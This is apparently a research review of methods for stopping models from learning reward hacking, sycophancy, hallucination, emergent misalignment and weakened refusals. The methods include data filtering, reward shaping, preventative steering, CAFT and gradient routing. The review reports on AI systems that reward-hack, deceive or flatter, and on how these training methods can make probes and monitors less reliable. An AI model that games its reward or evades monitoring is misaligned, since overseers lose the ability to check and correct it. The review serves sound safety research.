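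In mathematics, stopping early accounts for about 25 of the 31 points that separate the best model from the one that trained to the end with the leak. The filter added the rest. It still missed some hacks, since 12% of the mathematics answers it selected failed the test with the wrong leak, compared with 29% of those TRACE selected. As in the group of eight, the model learned from these missed hacks just as it did from honest answers. But because the developer filters only once, the missed hacks can't multiply over hundreds of further rounds.

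The researchers didn't test GRIFT as a filter at every step of reinforcement learning, and it would be hard to use that way. They report that scoring an attempt took 2.8 minutes on average, which is surprisingly slow for such small models. A single machine would therefore need about 12 hours to score a batch of 256. The clusters would also need new labels as the model changed.

The results also don't show whether the filter affects the accuracy of later probes. Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with a linear classifier on activations, but that classifier's F1 score stayed near 50% throughout. Linear probes did well in the coding benchmark before training, so either the use of a hidden leak is unusually hard to read from activations or this classifier was weak.

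GRIFT also stops working once most attempts are hacks, because its clustering algorithm tends to split attempts into two groups of similar size. In mathematics, its F1 score fell from 77% at step 5 to 16% at step 20, when more than 90% of the model's answers were hacks. A developer would have had about 15 steps to use it.

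## Filtering and reweighting a dataset before training

A developer can also filter a fixed dataset before training begins. Unlike a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning, the dataset doesn't change in response to the filter. If 300 of 10,000 examples show an unwanted behaviour and a probe catches 200 of them, the 100 missed examples can still teach the behaviour, but their number doesn't grow during training. The developer also computes the probe's scores beforehand, so training never rewards the model for lowering them.

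The examples that the probe misses still carry a risk for monitoring. A model trained on them may learn a form of the behaviour that the same probe also misses, so a held-out detector is a better check on the result than the probe used for filtering.

The pressure becomes stronger again when the model helps write its next dataset. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are cheats that the filter never catches, and the rest are honest attempts, half of which fail. The developer keeps every answer that passes both the task's tests and the filter, and trains the next version to imitate them. Cheats always pass and honest attempts pass half the time, so the odds of cheating double in each round. If honest attempts don't improve, cheats make up 46% of answers after four rounds.

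Repeatedly filtering the same data and retraining creates weaker selection pressure than reinforcement learning does. A developer who tries 20 filters and keeps the model with the lowest probe reading is selecting partly for models that the probe misreads. But that one choice carries at most 4.3 bits of information, whereas reinforcement learning selects again at every step.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

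Before filtering, a developer needs to know what to look for. The Goodfire paper *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset. It studied Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, which contains 259,922 preference pairs.

The researchers trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. A single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to fire on the same texts into 814 clusters. They sorted most of the preference pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response. They ignored which response was chosen when sorting, because otherwise the groups would already contain the pattern they wanted to test for.

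For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one. It counts as −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. The average over a cluster is u. If four of a cluster's ten features appear only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response, u is 0.3. The prediction for a group of pairs is then

Δ = average u inside the group − average u in all other pairs.

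Subtracting the outside average removes differences that appear across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. The researchers also split the data in half and kept only effects that had the same sign in both halves.

This is the feature-led view. In the prompt-led view, we pick a kind of prompt and compare its chosen and rejected responses. This can show, for instance, whether the data favours refusing dangerous requests or harmless ones. An overall count of refusals would combine the two.

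To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO training and measured how much each cluster's activity changed. The feature-led predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-led ones for 58%. The lower figure is unsurprising, since many kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data and barely affect the model. Both tests used prompts from the training data and measured the outcome with SAE features, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on new prompts or behaviour that the SAE can't represent.

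The analysis also found pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. After DPO on Dolci, the rate of harmful responses on a set of safety tests rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. The model also answered 99% of harmless requests, up from 89%, so it had learned to refuse less in general, which was partly an improvement.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Once developers have found an unwanted concept, they can remove the examples that teach it or correct the reward. Bhalla and colleagues justify the second option with a standard result about training that maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal outcome is

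π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward and β controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. If the reward implicitly includes a bonus for some concept, the bonus multiplies the probability of every answer that shows it. With β = 1, a bonus of 0.7 for bold text about doubles the odds of a bold answer over an equally good plain one. The correction is

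r′ = r − λs,

where s is the concept's score and λ the strength of the correction, as in reinforcement learning. If λs equals the hidden bonus, the doubling disappears. A negative λ strengthens the concept instead.

DPO has no separate reward to correct, so the researchers add the score to its loss, which becomes

−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)).

Here Δ is how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the starting model does. The chosen response has score s⁺, the rejected one has score s⁻, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Differentiating this loss shows that the correction changes only how strongly each pair affects the model's updates, by giving the pair a weight of σ(−βΔ − λ(s⁺ − s⁻)). At the start of training Δ is 0, so without the correction every pair has a weight of 0.5. With λ = 2, a pair whose chosen response scores 1 point higher on the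 concept than the rejected one has a weight of 0.12, and a pair whose chosen response scores 1 point lower has a weight of 0.88.

Reward shaping in preference training reweights the dataset. Filtering out a pair sets its weight to 0. Filtering can stop a pair from teaching a concept, while reward shaping can also strengthen pairs that teach the opposite. In the refusal experiments, the researchers computed the scores once, on the frozen model from before DPO.

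### Four methods on formatting

Bhalla and colleagues compared several methods on a habit that a simple text search can measure. DPO on Dolci makes a model use more bold text, emojis, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. In each run, the researchers targeted one of these five formats and measured all of them. Besides reward shaping, they tested three methods that change the training data or the prompts:

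- Example filtering drops whole pairs that contain the format.
- Token filtering keeps the pair but removes the relevant tokens from training.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the format. The model can then learn to use the format when asked, not as a general habit, and the developer leaves the instruction out after training.

Token filtering and reward shaping most consistently returned formatting to its pre-DPO level, and they mostly preserved accuracy on reasoning tests. However, results varied a lot depending on the tool that supplied the scores.

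With every method, targeting one format usually reduced the others too. Linear probes were particularly prone to this because they responded to formatting in general, even though the researchers had included examples of another format among the negatives when fitting each probe. The linear probe for tables had an F1 score of only 0.60 on single tokens, compared with 0.997 for a probe that also used the preceding tokens. SAE features were more specific but reduced the targeted format less, probably because an SAE splits a concept such as bold text into several features for different contexts, and the researchers used only one.

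Token filtering also depends on the behaviour being confined to a few words. In an earlier check, the researchers altered about 5% of the training data to teach traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. The other methods usually suppressed these traits well, but token filtering was less reliable for broad traits like overconfidence, which are expressed across the whole answer.

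### Restoring refusals

To address the weakened safeguards, the researchers scored every response by its highest reading along a refusal direction and dropped up to 5% of pairs, starting with those in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. They also tried keeping all the pairs and using reward shaping to strengthen refusals. They left inoculation prompting out of the results because it gave no consistent improvement.

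The table shows the best setting of each method. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful responses on the safety tests, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on a different preference dataset from the Tulu 3 project, and DPO on that dataset had the same kind of effect.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
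|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 89 | 21.7 / 99 | 15.6 / 96 | 4.0 / 84 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 90 | 13.2 / 98 | 5.8 / 93 | 1.4 / 80 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 98 | 3.4 / 96 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88 | 19.7 / 98 | 5.0 / 94 | 0.3 / 86 |

Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful responses in every model. But it also made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than before DPO. Filtering left all four models at least slightly better on both measures than before DPO, which makes it the better choice for a developer who cares about unnecessary refusals. The filtered data still included pairs that favoured refusing, which is probably why harmful responses fell below their original level.

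Neither method reduced the models' abilities much. Average accuracy on 17 reasoning tests stayed within about a point of ordinary DPO, and in some cases was slightly higher. These comparisons probably make both methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers tried several settings on the smaller models and reported the best.

### When the behaviour survives filtering

The methods worked much less well on four narrower behaviours that the prompt-led view had found. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B more often praised users for nonsensical physics questions, wrote crude comic fan fiction, recognised benchmarks from descriptions, and invented links when asked for resources on sensitive topics.

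The researchers scored the fan fiction by how many of the genre's typical elements each story contained. The average score rose from 3.26 before DPO to 3.87 after it. It still rose to 3.91 when they removed the relevant group of prompts (0.3% of the data), and to 3.83 when they removed prompts that contained particular keywords. Filtering didn't prevent the rise in benchmark recognition either. The model named the right benchmark 8% of the time before DPO and 25% after it, or 28% when the researchers filtered out the relevant prompts.

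Inventing links was the only one of the four behaviours that any intervention reduced by a statistically significant amount. Across 100 prompts, the model invented 37 links before DPO and 412 after it. Dropping the 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a link lowered the count to 354, undoing only about 15% of the increase.

The model may have written fan fiction because it had already learned to do so during supervised fine-tuning, which comes before DPO. The researchers found a much larger group of such stories in the data for that stage. Other preference pairs that encourage fiction in general could then have strengthened the habit, even after the filter removed every obvious example. Filtering one stage of training can't undo what an earlier stage taught, and a behaviour may also depend on examples that don't show it.

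Reward shaping has a related limit. Increasing λ brought sycophancy back down to roughly its level before DPO but no lower, and high values of λ reduced accuracy. Sycophancy was already common before DPO, and the preference data contained few clear examples of it beyond the physics questions.

Reward shaping works better when the data clearly contains the trait. Raising λ from 1 to 32 made a model steadily more playful, but the loss in reasoning accuracy grew from 0.3 to 10.7 percentage points. To encourage poetic language, the researchers applied the correction only to about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, 2.4% of the data, and accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary DPO even at λ = 64. A developer can therefore avoid much of the accuracy loss by reweighting only the examples where the trait matters.

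### Removing single tokens from pretraining

Filtering during pretraining avoids a problem with later filtering, which is that the model may already have learned the behaviour in an earlier stage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to stop models from learning medicine while letting them learn biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities.

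The labels came from an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B. A language model picked out the features with medical descriptions, and 600 of them passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not just its last word.

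Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to fit a probe on a much smaller model. They pretrained that model to read text in both directions, because whether a word like "virus" is medical may depend on what follows it. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.81 for a probe on a larger general-purpose model, and running it took a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

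Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and trained the model only on the rest. An unfiltered model would need 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model did. When they dropped whole documents instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects.

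The advantage over dropping whole documents comes from text that is only partly medical. If a long article on farming mentions a disease once, a document filter must either keep the mention or remove the article. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. However, Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples the filter misses.

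When the researchers flipped some of the probe's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the probe's cutoff to remove more text can compensate for a poor probe, but this also removes more useful text. A larger model can learn what it needs from the text that remains, so this approach mainly suits developers with plenty of compute.

### Scoring examples by what they would change

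A filter for medical words works because medical knowledge comes mostly from medical text. Character traits are harder to filter for, since an example may shift a model's character without openly showing the trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for character traits.

The method needs only a description of the trait to start. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model write five pairs of opposite instructions for each trait. In each pair, one instruction told their model to show the trait and the other told it to do the reverse. Their model answered 240 questions under each instruction, giving 2,400 answers per trait. A second language model removed answers that hadn't followed the instructions, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest.

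To screen data, a developer compares each training answer with what the model would have written itself. For a prompt x, a training answer y and the model's own answer y′, the projection difference is

d = ⟨h(x, y) − h(x, y′), v⟩,

where h is the average activation over an answer and v is the persona vector. Suppose a flattering training answer has a reading of 3.0 on sycophancy and the model's own answer has 2.8. The training answer is flattering but would teach the model little. An answer that reads 1.5 where the model's own reads −0.5 looks milder but would change the model more. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this measure catches examples that ordinary language model filters miss. The main extra cost is that the model has to answer every prompt in the dataset.

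Influence functions estimate more directly how much training on an example would change a behaviour, by comparing the gradient the example would produce with the gradient of that behaviour. The usual version measures the behaviour through particular test answers and tends to give high scores to examples worded like those answers. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead uses a concept direction as the target and finds examples that are closer to the behaviour in meaning. With both versions, removing a small share of the data reliably reduced misalignment. The paper also suggests that filtering groups of related examples may be more robust than judging each one separately.

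*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applied influence functions to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly in general. All the models tested became misaligned, but the most influential examples differed between models, so a developer may have to repeat the influence scoring for each new model. The researchers also scored examples with a written rubric for qualities such as how wrong and how assertive the advice was. Filtering by this rubric worked less well than filtering by influence, and the researchers couldn't explain what made some examples more harmful than others.

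A low score doesn't prove that an example is safe. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Whether monitoring still works afterwards

To measure directly how much a filter weakens monitoring, researchers would have to compare how well a detector works on models trained with and without it. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford did this, but both groups ran related tests.

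Bhalla and colleagues took the refusal direction from the model before DPO, added it to the trained models' activations at various strengths and counted how often the models refused. After filtering or reward shaping, the old direction still controlled refusals about as well as a newly computed one, but one form of steering during training weakened its effect. This suggests that filtering and reward shaping leave the model's representation of refusal largely intact. However, the experiment did not test detection, and the old direction could have become less accurate as a probe even if adding it still changes behaviour.

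Rathi and Radford fitted new linear probes to their filtered models. The probes separated medical from other text nearly as well as probes on unfiltered models did, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. To explain this, the researchers propose that a filtered model can detect that medical text is unfamiliar without representing much of its meaning. A monitor on such a model could probably still detect a forbidden subject, but it might not reliably distinguish dangerous questions on that subject from harmless ones.

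Unfamiliarity would help much less with deception or reward hacking, which use ordinary words and code. Toxic language is a closer comparison, because its words also occur in harmless text. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies where models pretrained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. If the same holds for deception, removing examples of it from pretraining could make a model less likely to deceive but also leave it with a poorer representation of deception for a probe to detect.

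## Adding or removing concept directions during training

Instead of filtering the data, a developer can keep it and edit the model's activations during training, so that the same examples change the weights in a different way. Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the activations. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does the opposite and deletes the direction. In both cases the developer stops making the edit once training ends. For an activation vector h and a direction v of length 1, the two edits are

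preventative steering: h ← h + αv

CAFT: h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v,

where α is the strength of the steering. To delete several directions at once, CAFT uses h ← h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space.

Adding a flattery vector to a model's activations during training can keep the model from becoming more sycophantic. Suppose that v represents flattery, that the activations on a flattering training answer have a reading of 1 along v, and that the model would predict the answer best with a reading of 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until the reading rises by 4. If the developer adds 4v during training, the reading is already 5, so training doesn't change the weights to raise it. The reading returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector after training. If the developer adds 6v instead, the reading is 7, so training lowers it by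 2. Removing the vector then leaves a reading of −1, which is below the original 1.

CAFT sets the activation's component along the concept direction v to 0, whatever the weights are. Changing the weights to increase that component therefore can't reduce the loss, so the gradient has no component along v. But a real trait rarely depends on one direction, so steering may leave part of the trait for the weights to learn, and CAFT may let the trait develop along other directions.

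### What preventative steering prevents and what it costs

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested preventative steering with the same persona vectors they had used to flag training data. It suppressed traits that the data would otherwise have taught and largely preserved MMLU scores. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) then applied it to the more ordinary task of teaching a model new facts. To a model, a true fact it has never seen looks much like an invented one, so learning to state such facts may also make it more likely to make things up.

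In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 different questions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more. Adding the hallucination vector at every layer during training brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy reached only 79%, so the model learned about a sixth less than it otherwise would have. The alternative is to train normally and subtract the vector whenever the finished model answers a question. This also removed the extra hallucination, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% and MMLU scores dropped substantially.

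Chen and Arditi also steered during training on harmless medical answers, which don't teach any of the unwanted traits. MMLU scores barely changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. This matches the example with 6v, where the developer adds more of the trait than the data would teach.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, independently tested the method on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with and without an "evil" vector. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions on the same topics as the training data.

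| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steering | Same subject, no steering | Same subject, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering reduced general misalignment by 96.6% on average, and the models also gave fewer incoherent answers. But on three of the four datasets, the models learned much less of the narrow behaviour too. That is welcome when the narrow behaviour is bad legal advice, but it means steering can block more of the training data's content than the developer intended. Steering didn't interfere with learning harmless material in the supervised tests. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, accuracy after training was 49% with steering and 42% without it.

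Steering worked much worse in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO, which normally raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. Inoculation prompting did no harm in the same test. The vector may have done harm because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so making those attempts worse also makes its training data worse. The experiment was small, but it is a serious reason for caution about using steering against reward hacking.

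The vector took less than an hour to compute on one processor, but a simpler method that doesn't change the activations did about as well in the supervised tests. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary instruction data into the training data, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment by 94.3% without blocking the narrow behaviour.

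Side effects can also go unnoticed when MMLU scores stay stable. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that taught them to hallucinate, and raised the strength of a hallucination vector from 0 to 3. MMLU scores changed by at most about two points, but the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 61% to 22% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% for Qwen2.5-14B. The hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and the vector may mostly have counteracted this.

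This side effect was good, but a developer can't count on that. When Tang and colleagues used a sycophancy vector with sycophantic training data, the safety tests gave conflicting results on whether the models had become safer. For Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate stayed at 48%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

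The hallucination vector also reduced hallucination surprisingly little, leaving it at 70% or higher in all three models. Chen and Arditi had removed all of the increase, but they steered at every layer and trained on true facts, while Tang and colleagues steered at one layer and trained on hallucinated answers. Either difference could explain the different results.

### Whether steering and inoculation prompting work the same way

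Preventative steering uses a vector to supply the unwanted trait during training, and inoculation prompting uses a prompt. The vector or prompt is then removed after training. A common explanation for both methods is that the vector or prompt already accounts for the trait in the data, which leaves less for the weights to learn. Grant and colleagues tested this explanation, mainly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers with an evil persona.

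To make steering and prompting comparable, the researchers rewrote the evil answers in capital letters and chose a strength for each method at which the model still learned to write in capitals about half the time, compared with 99% without either method. At these strengths, a language model judge scored the model trained on the original evil answers 33 out of 100 for evil with steering and 32 with prompting, compared with 92 without either. Stronger settings stopped nearly all of the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals, so both methods can block a harmless habit that appears in the same data.

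The vector wasn't merely a cue for when to be evil, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil behaviour in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%. But context mattered somewhat. Most of the evil behaviour that remained after the defences disappeared when the researchers tested the models with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

To see how each method changed the training signal, the researchers measured the cosine between the evil direction and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. Without a defence it was +0.012, so training pushed towards evil. With the prompts it was +0.002, close to no push at all. With steering it was −0.021, so training pushed away from evil. (The values are small because the gradient has thousands of components, most of which have little to do with the persona.)

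The two methods also affected the loss differently. The prompts lowered the average loss per token on the evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36, as the common explanation predicts. The vector raised it to 3.97 at the strength used in the main experiments. The vector lowered the loss only at strengths of about 1 or less, but its protection kept improving at much higher strengths, with the score for evil falling from 63 at a strength of 1 to 33 at 2 and 3 at 9.

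These measurements are closely connected. If gₜ is the gradient of the total loss L with respect to the activations at token t, then

dL/dα = Σₜ ⟨gₜ, v⟩.

This sum is negative as long as stronger steering lowers the loss, so gradient descent pushes the activations further along v. Once stronger steering starts to raise the loss, the sum becomes positive and gradient descent pushes the activations in the opposite direction. In the flattery example, this change happens at 4v. In the experiment, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. Most of the useful strengths were therefore in the range where training counteracts the added vector.

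This probably helps explain why steering can remove a trait a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model they had trained to be evil and trained it further on the same data. Its score ended 61 points lower with steering than without a defence. Using prompts drawn at random from a set of three instead made a difference of less than 1 point. A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better on a mildly evil model, lowering its score from 34 to about 25, but steering lowered it to 2.

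After one pass through the evil data, the model's evil score was 90 normally but 0.5 when the researchers forced the gradient away from evil. Forcing the gradient towards evil during training on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 98. But deleting the gradient's component along the evil direction barely changed the score of an undefended model and raised that of a steered model only from 24 to 43. Much of the protection from steering therefore came from something else.

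Steering and prompting overlap but aren't the same, and neither has a complete explanation yet. In all nine combinations of trait and model in the main comparison, steering left the push pointing away from the trait, either by reversing it or by strengthening it. The size of the shift didn't predict how well the defence worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, prompting reduced the score for evil to about 1, while steering left it at 56 despite producing a larger shift.

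The cosine could still be useful as a quick check before training, since it requires only the original model and a sample of the data. It correctly predicted that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector would offer little protection against evil. It was misleading for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, where the gradient shifted strongly but the score fell only from 99 to 86. Together with Tang and colleagues' results, this suggests that hallucination is hard to prevent by steering at one layer.

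### Deleting a direction with CAFT

CAFT usually needs a trial run to find the directions to delete. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, who developed the method in 2025, compare a model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They look for the main directions of change, or for the SAE features that changed. A person or language model then reads the texts that activate each one most strongly. Finally, they fine-tune the original model with the unwanted directions deleted. Compared with preventative steering, CAFT therefore adds a training run and the work of interpreting the directions.

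CAFT's deletion is the same operation that failed in Fel and colleagues' simplified network, which learned the unwanted feature again. CAFT is more likely to work against emergent misalignment because a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general. Training on openly evil answers should be harder to handle, as with the pirate speech, because the model can't predict those answers well without learning the trait.

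Deleting a direction may also work by steering the model rather than by blocking learning. If the activations have a component of −3 along a unit "evil" direction v, setting it to 0 is the same as adding 3v, and CAFT would then be a form of preventative steering. If the component starts at +3, the same deletion steers away from evil. Zero has no special meaning in activation space, so a developer can't tell which will happen without measuring the components first.

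CAFT's developers tested how much of its effect comes from changing the activations and how much from changing the gradient. They used the Qwen model and the Mistral model from their original experiments on emergent misalignment. In the first variant, they subtracted ⟨h, v⟩v as before but treated it as a constant when computing the gradient. The forward pass was the same as in CAFT, but the gradient could still push the weights along v. In the second variant, they left the activations unchanged and removed only the gradient's component along v.

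Changing only the activations reduced misalignment almost as much as full CAFT did in one of the two models, but not at all in the other. In that other model, changing only the gradient recovered most of CAFT's effect. CAFT can therefore act like preventative steering in one model and by blocking learning in another, and its developers don't know what determines which happens.

The gradient-only version's success seems to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that deleting the gradient along the evil direction did almost nothing for an undefended model. The choice of directions may explain the difference. CAFT takes its directions from what fine-tuning changed, whereas a persona vector comes from prompting the model to be evil before any fine-tuning. A gradient edit can only block directions that training would have used. Steering is less restricted, because any vector that makes the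 model behave in the unwanted way might reduce what the weights have to learn.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared CAFT and preventative steering in nine setups. Each dataset taught a wanted trait together with an unwanted one, for example answering in French and giving dangerous advice on extreme sports. On average, CAFT was worse than steering at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and for the four emergent misalignment datasets the researchers reported the best of three steering vectors. They also took CAFT's directions from a separate model trained to show only the unwanted trait, so the result may not apply to the original CAFT method.

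Their own proposal replaces the steering vector with a small set of added weights. They train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, freeze them, attach them while the model learns the task, and then discard them. This should help when a trait is too complex for a single vector, or when a prompt can't make the model show it. In three setups where prompting couldn't produce the trait, the basic version of this method suppressed it every time, while preventative steering worked in two. But on average, the basic version kept less of the wanted trait than steering did.

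### How the representation can move without a detector score

Both edits keep the ordinary training loss, which doesn't depend on any probe's output. Training therefore doesn't directly reward making a trait harder to detect, which is an important advantage over penalties in the loss or reward. But the weights still adapt to the edited activations, and those adaptations remain after the developer removes the edit.

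Grant and colleagues measured one such change. After training on the evil answers without a defence, the model's average reading along the evil direction was 5.7 higher than the original model's. With inoculation prompting, it was 2.2 higher. With preventative steering, it was 7.0 lower once the vector was removed. The steered model still gave evil answers much more often than the original, so a monitor that relied on the average reading would wrongly rank it as less evil than the original. A probe might still separate evil answers from harmless ones within the steered model, but it would probably need a new cutoff.

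Later layers can also become less responsive to a direction. Bhalla and colleagues found evidence of this when they tried to strengthen refusals during DPO. Their first method reversed preventative steering by steering the model away from refusal on the chosen responses. This should force the weights to learn a stronger tendency to refuse, which would remain once the steering stopped.

After this training, adding the original model's refusal direction affected refusals less than it normally does. A direction recomputed from the trained model also had a weaker effect than usual, but the reduction was smaller. The training therefore did more than move the refusal direction, because otherwise recomputing it should have restored its full effect.

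Bhalla and colleagues argue that when a model is steered at a particular layer, training favors changes that counteract the edit. If later layers respond less to the refusal direction, the steering disturbs the model's predictions less, and the loss falls without the model learning to refuse more. This would explain both the disappointing effect on refusals and the weakened direction.

The researchers then steered on the rejected responses instead, adding the refusal direction while the model processed them. Some of these responses were refusals of harmful requests, so training on the preference data was teaching the model not to refuse. The added direction was meant to account for those refusals, in the same way that preventative steering accounts for an unwanted trait. This strengthened refusals more effectively and left the refusal direction closer to its normal strength, much as filtering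 and reward shaping did.

This is the clearest sign so far that editing activations can make a model harder to monitor, though the test didn't measure detection. A direction with less influence on behaviour would be less useful to an auditor for predicting what the model will do, and refitting it would only partly solve the problem.

CAFT deletes a concept direction during training, so later layers can't learn to rely on it, and the model may come to represent a useful concept with a different direction. Concept directions don't always move this way in ordinary training. In Fel and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs, the background direction barely moved unless they penalised the model for relying on it. A developer using CAFT could check whether the deletion causes movement by recomputing the direction at intervals, in runs with and without the deletion.

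Some evidence suggests that CAFT doesn't hide what a model has learned. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves traces in the activations that can reveal the subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether CAFT could remove these traces by deleting a direction at the model's middle layer throughout training. This weakened the traces only modestly, and substantial ones remained in every model tested. Auditors could therefore still use them to find out what a model has been trained on, though the result is discouraging for anyone trying to clean up the side effects of fine-tuning.

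## Controlling where in the network new learning is stored

Steering and CAFT edit activations during training to change what the model learns. A developer can instead restrict which weights a given example can update. This is a form of capacity allocation, which means deciding which parameters, and how many, can store a given kind of learning. In ordinary training every example can change every weight, so what a model learns from cheating gets mixed with what it learns from honest work. If what it learns from cheating is stored in separate weights, the developer can delete those weights before releasing the model.

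### Masking the weight update

The basic method is gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced. Backpropagation runs as usual, except that a mask multiplies parts of the gradient, and the mask depends on the training example. In simplified form, the update to weight j from example i is

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η · αᵢⱼ · ∂Lᵢ/∂θⱼ.

The weight learns from the example normally if αᵢⱼ is 1 and not at all if it is 0. The paper places the masks on the connections inside the network and allows other values, but most of its applications use only ones and zeros. The masks leave the activations unchanged, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction.

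In *Gradient Routing*, a talk about the same work, Turner (2024) gave the example of a small language model's knowledge of trees. The researchers added neurons to a few layers and trained the model on simple stories, letting words such as "tree" and "forest" update only the added neurons. They then deleted those neurons and retrained the model on stories about trees to see how easily the knowledge came back. Restoring it was almost as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen such stories, and much harder than restoring it after RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a finished model.

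Turner prefers this to a penalty, which may only teach a model to hide a capability. The labels also don't have to be complete. Suppose the developer misses half of the passages about trees. Training on the labelled half still builds features for trees in the extra neurons, and those features also help predict the unlabelled half. This reduces the error on the unlabelled passages, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Deleting the extra neurons can therefore also remove knowledge from the unlabelled passages.

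Gradient routing also works during pretraining. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put dangerous knowledge into separate modules that a developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. Anthropic cautions that nobody has tested this at frontier scale, and that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

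### How GRAFT trains a model

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which Ward and colleagues published in October 2026, applies routing to reward hacking. They freeze the original model and add two adapters, which are small sets of new neurons, to every layer. The feed-forward part of each layer then computes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x),

where g_R is the retain adapter, which the developer keeps, and g_F is the forget adapter, which the developer deletes. The adapters are the same size and have no effect at the start. Training then goes as follows.

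1. The model writes a group of attempts with both adapters on, and the environment rewards them as usual.
2. A monitor flags the attempts that it recognises as hacks.
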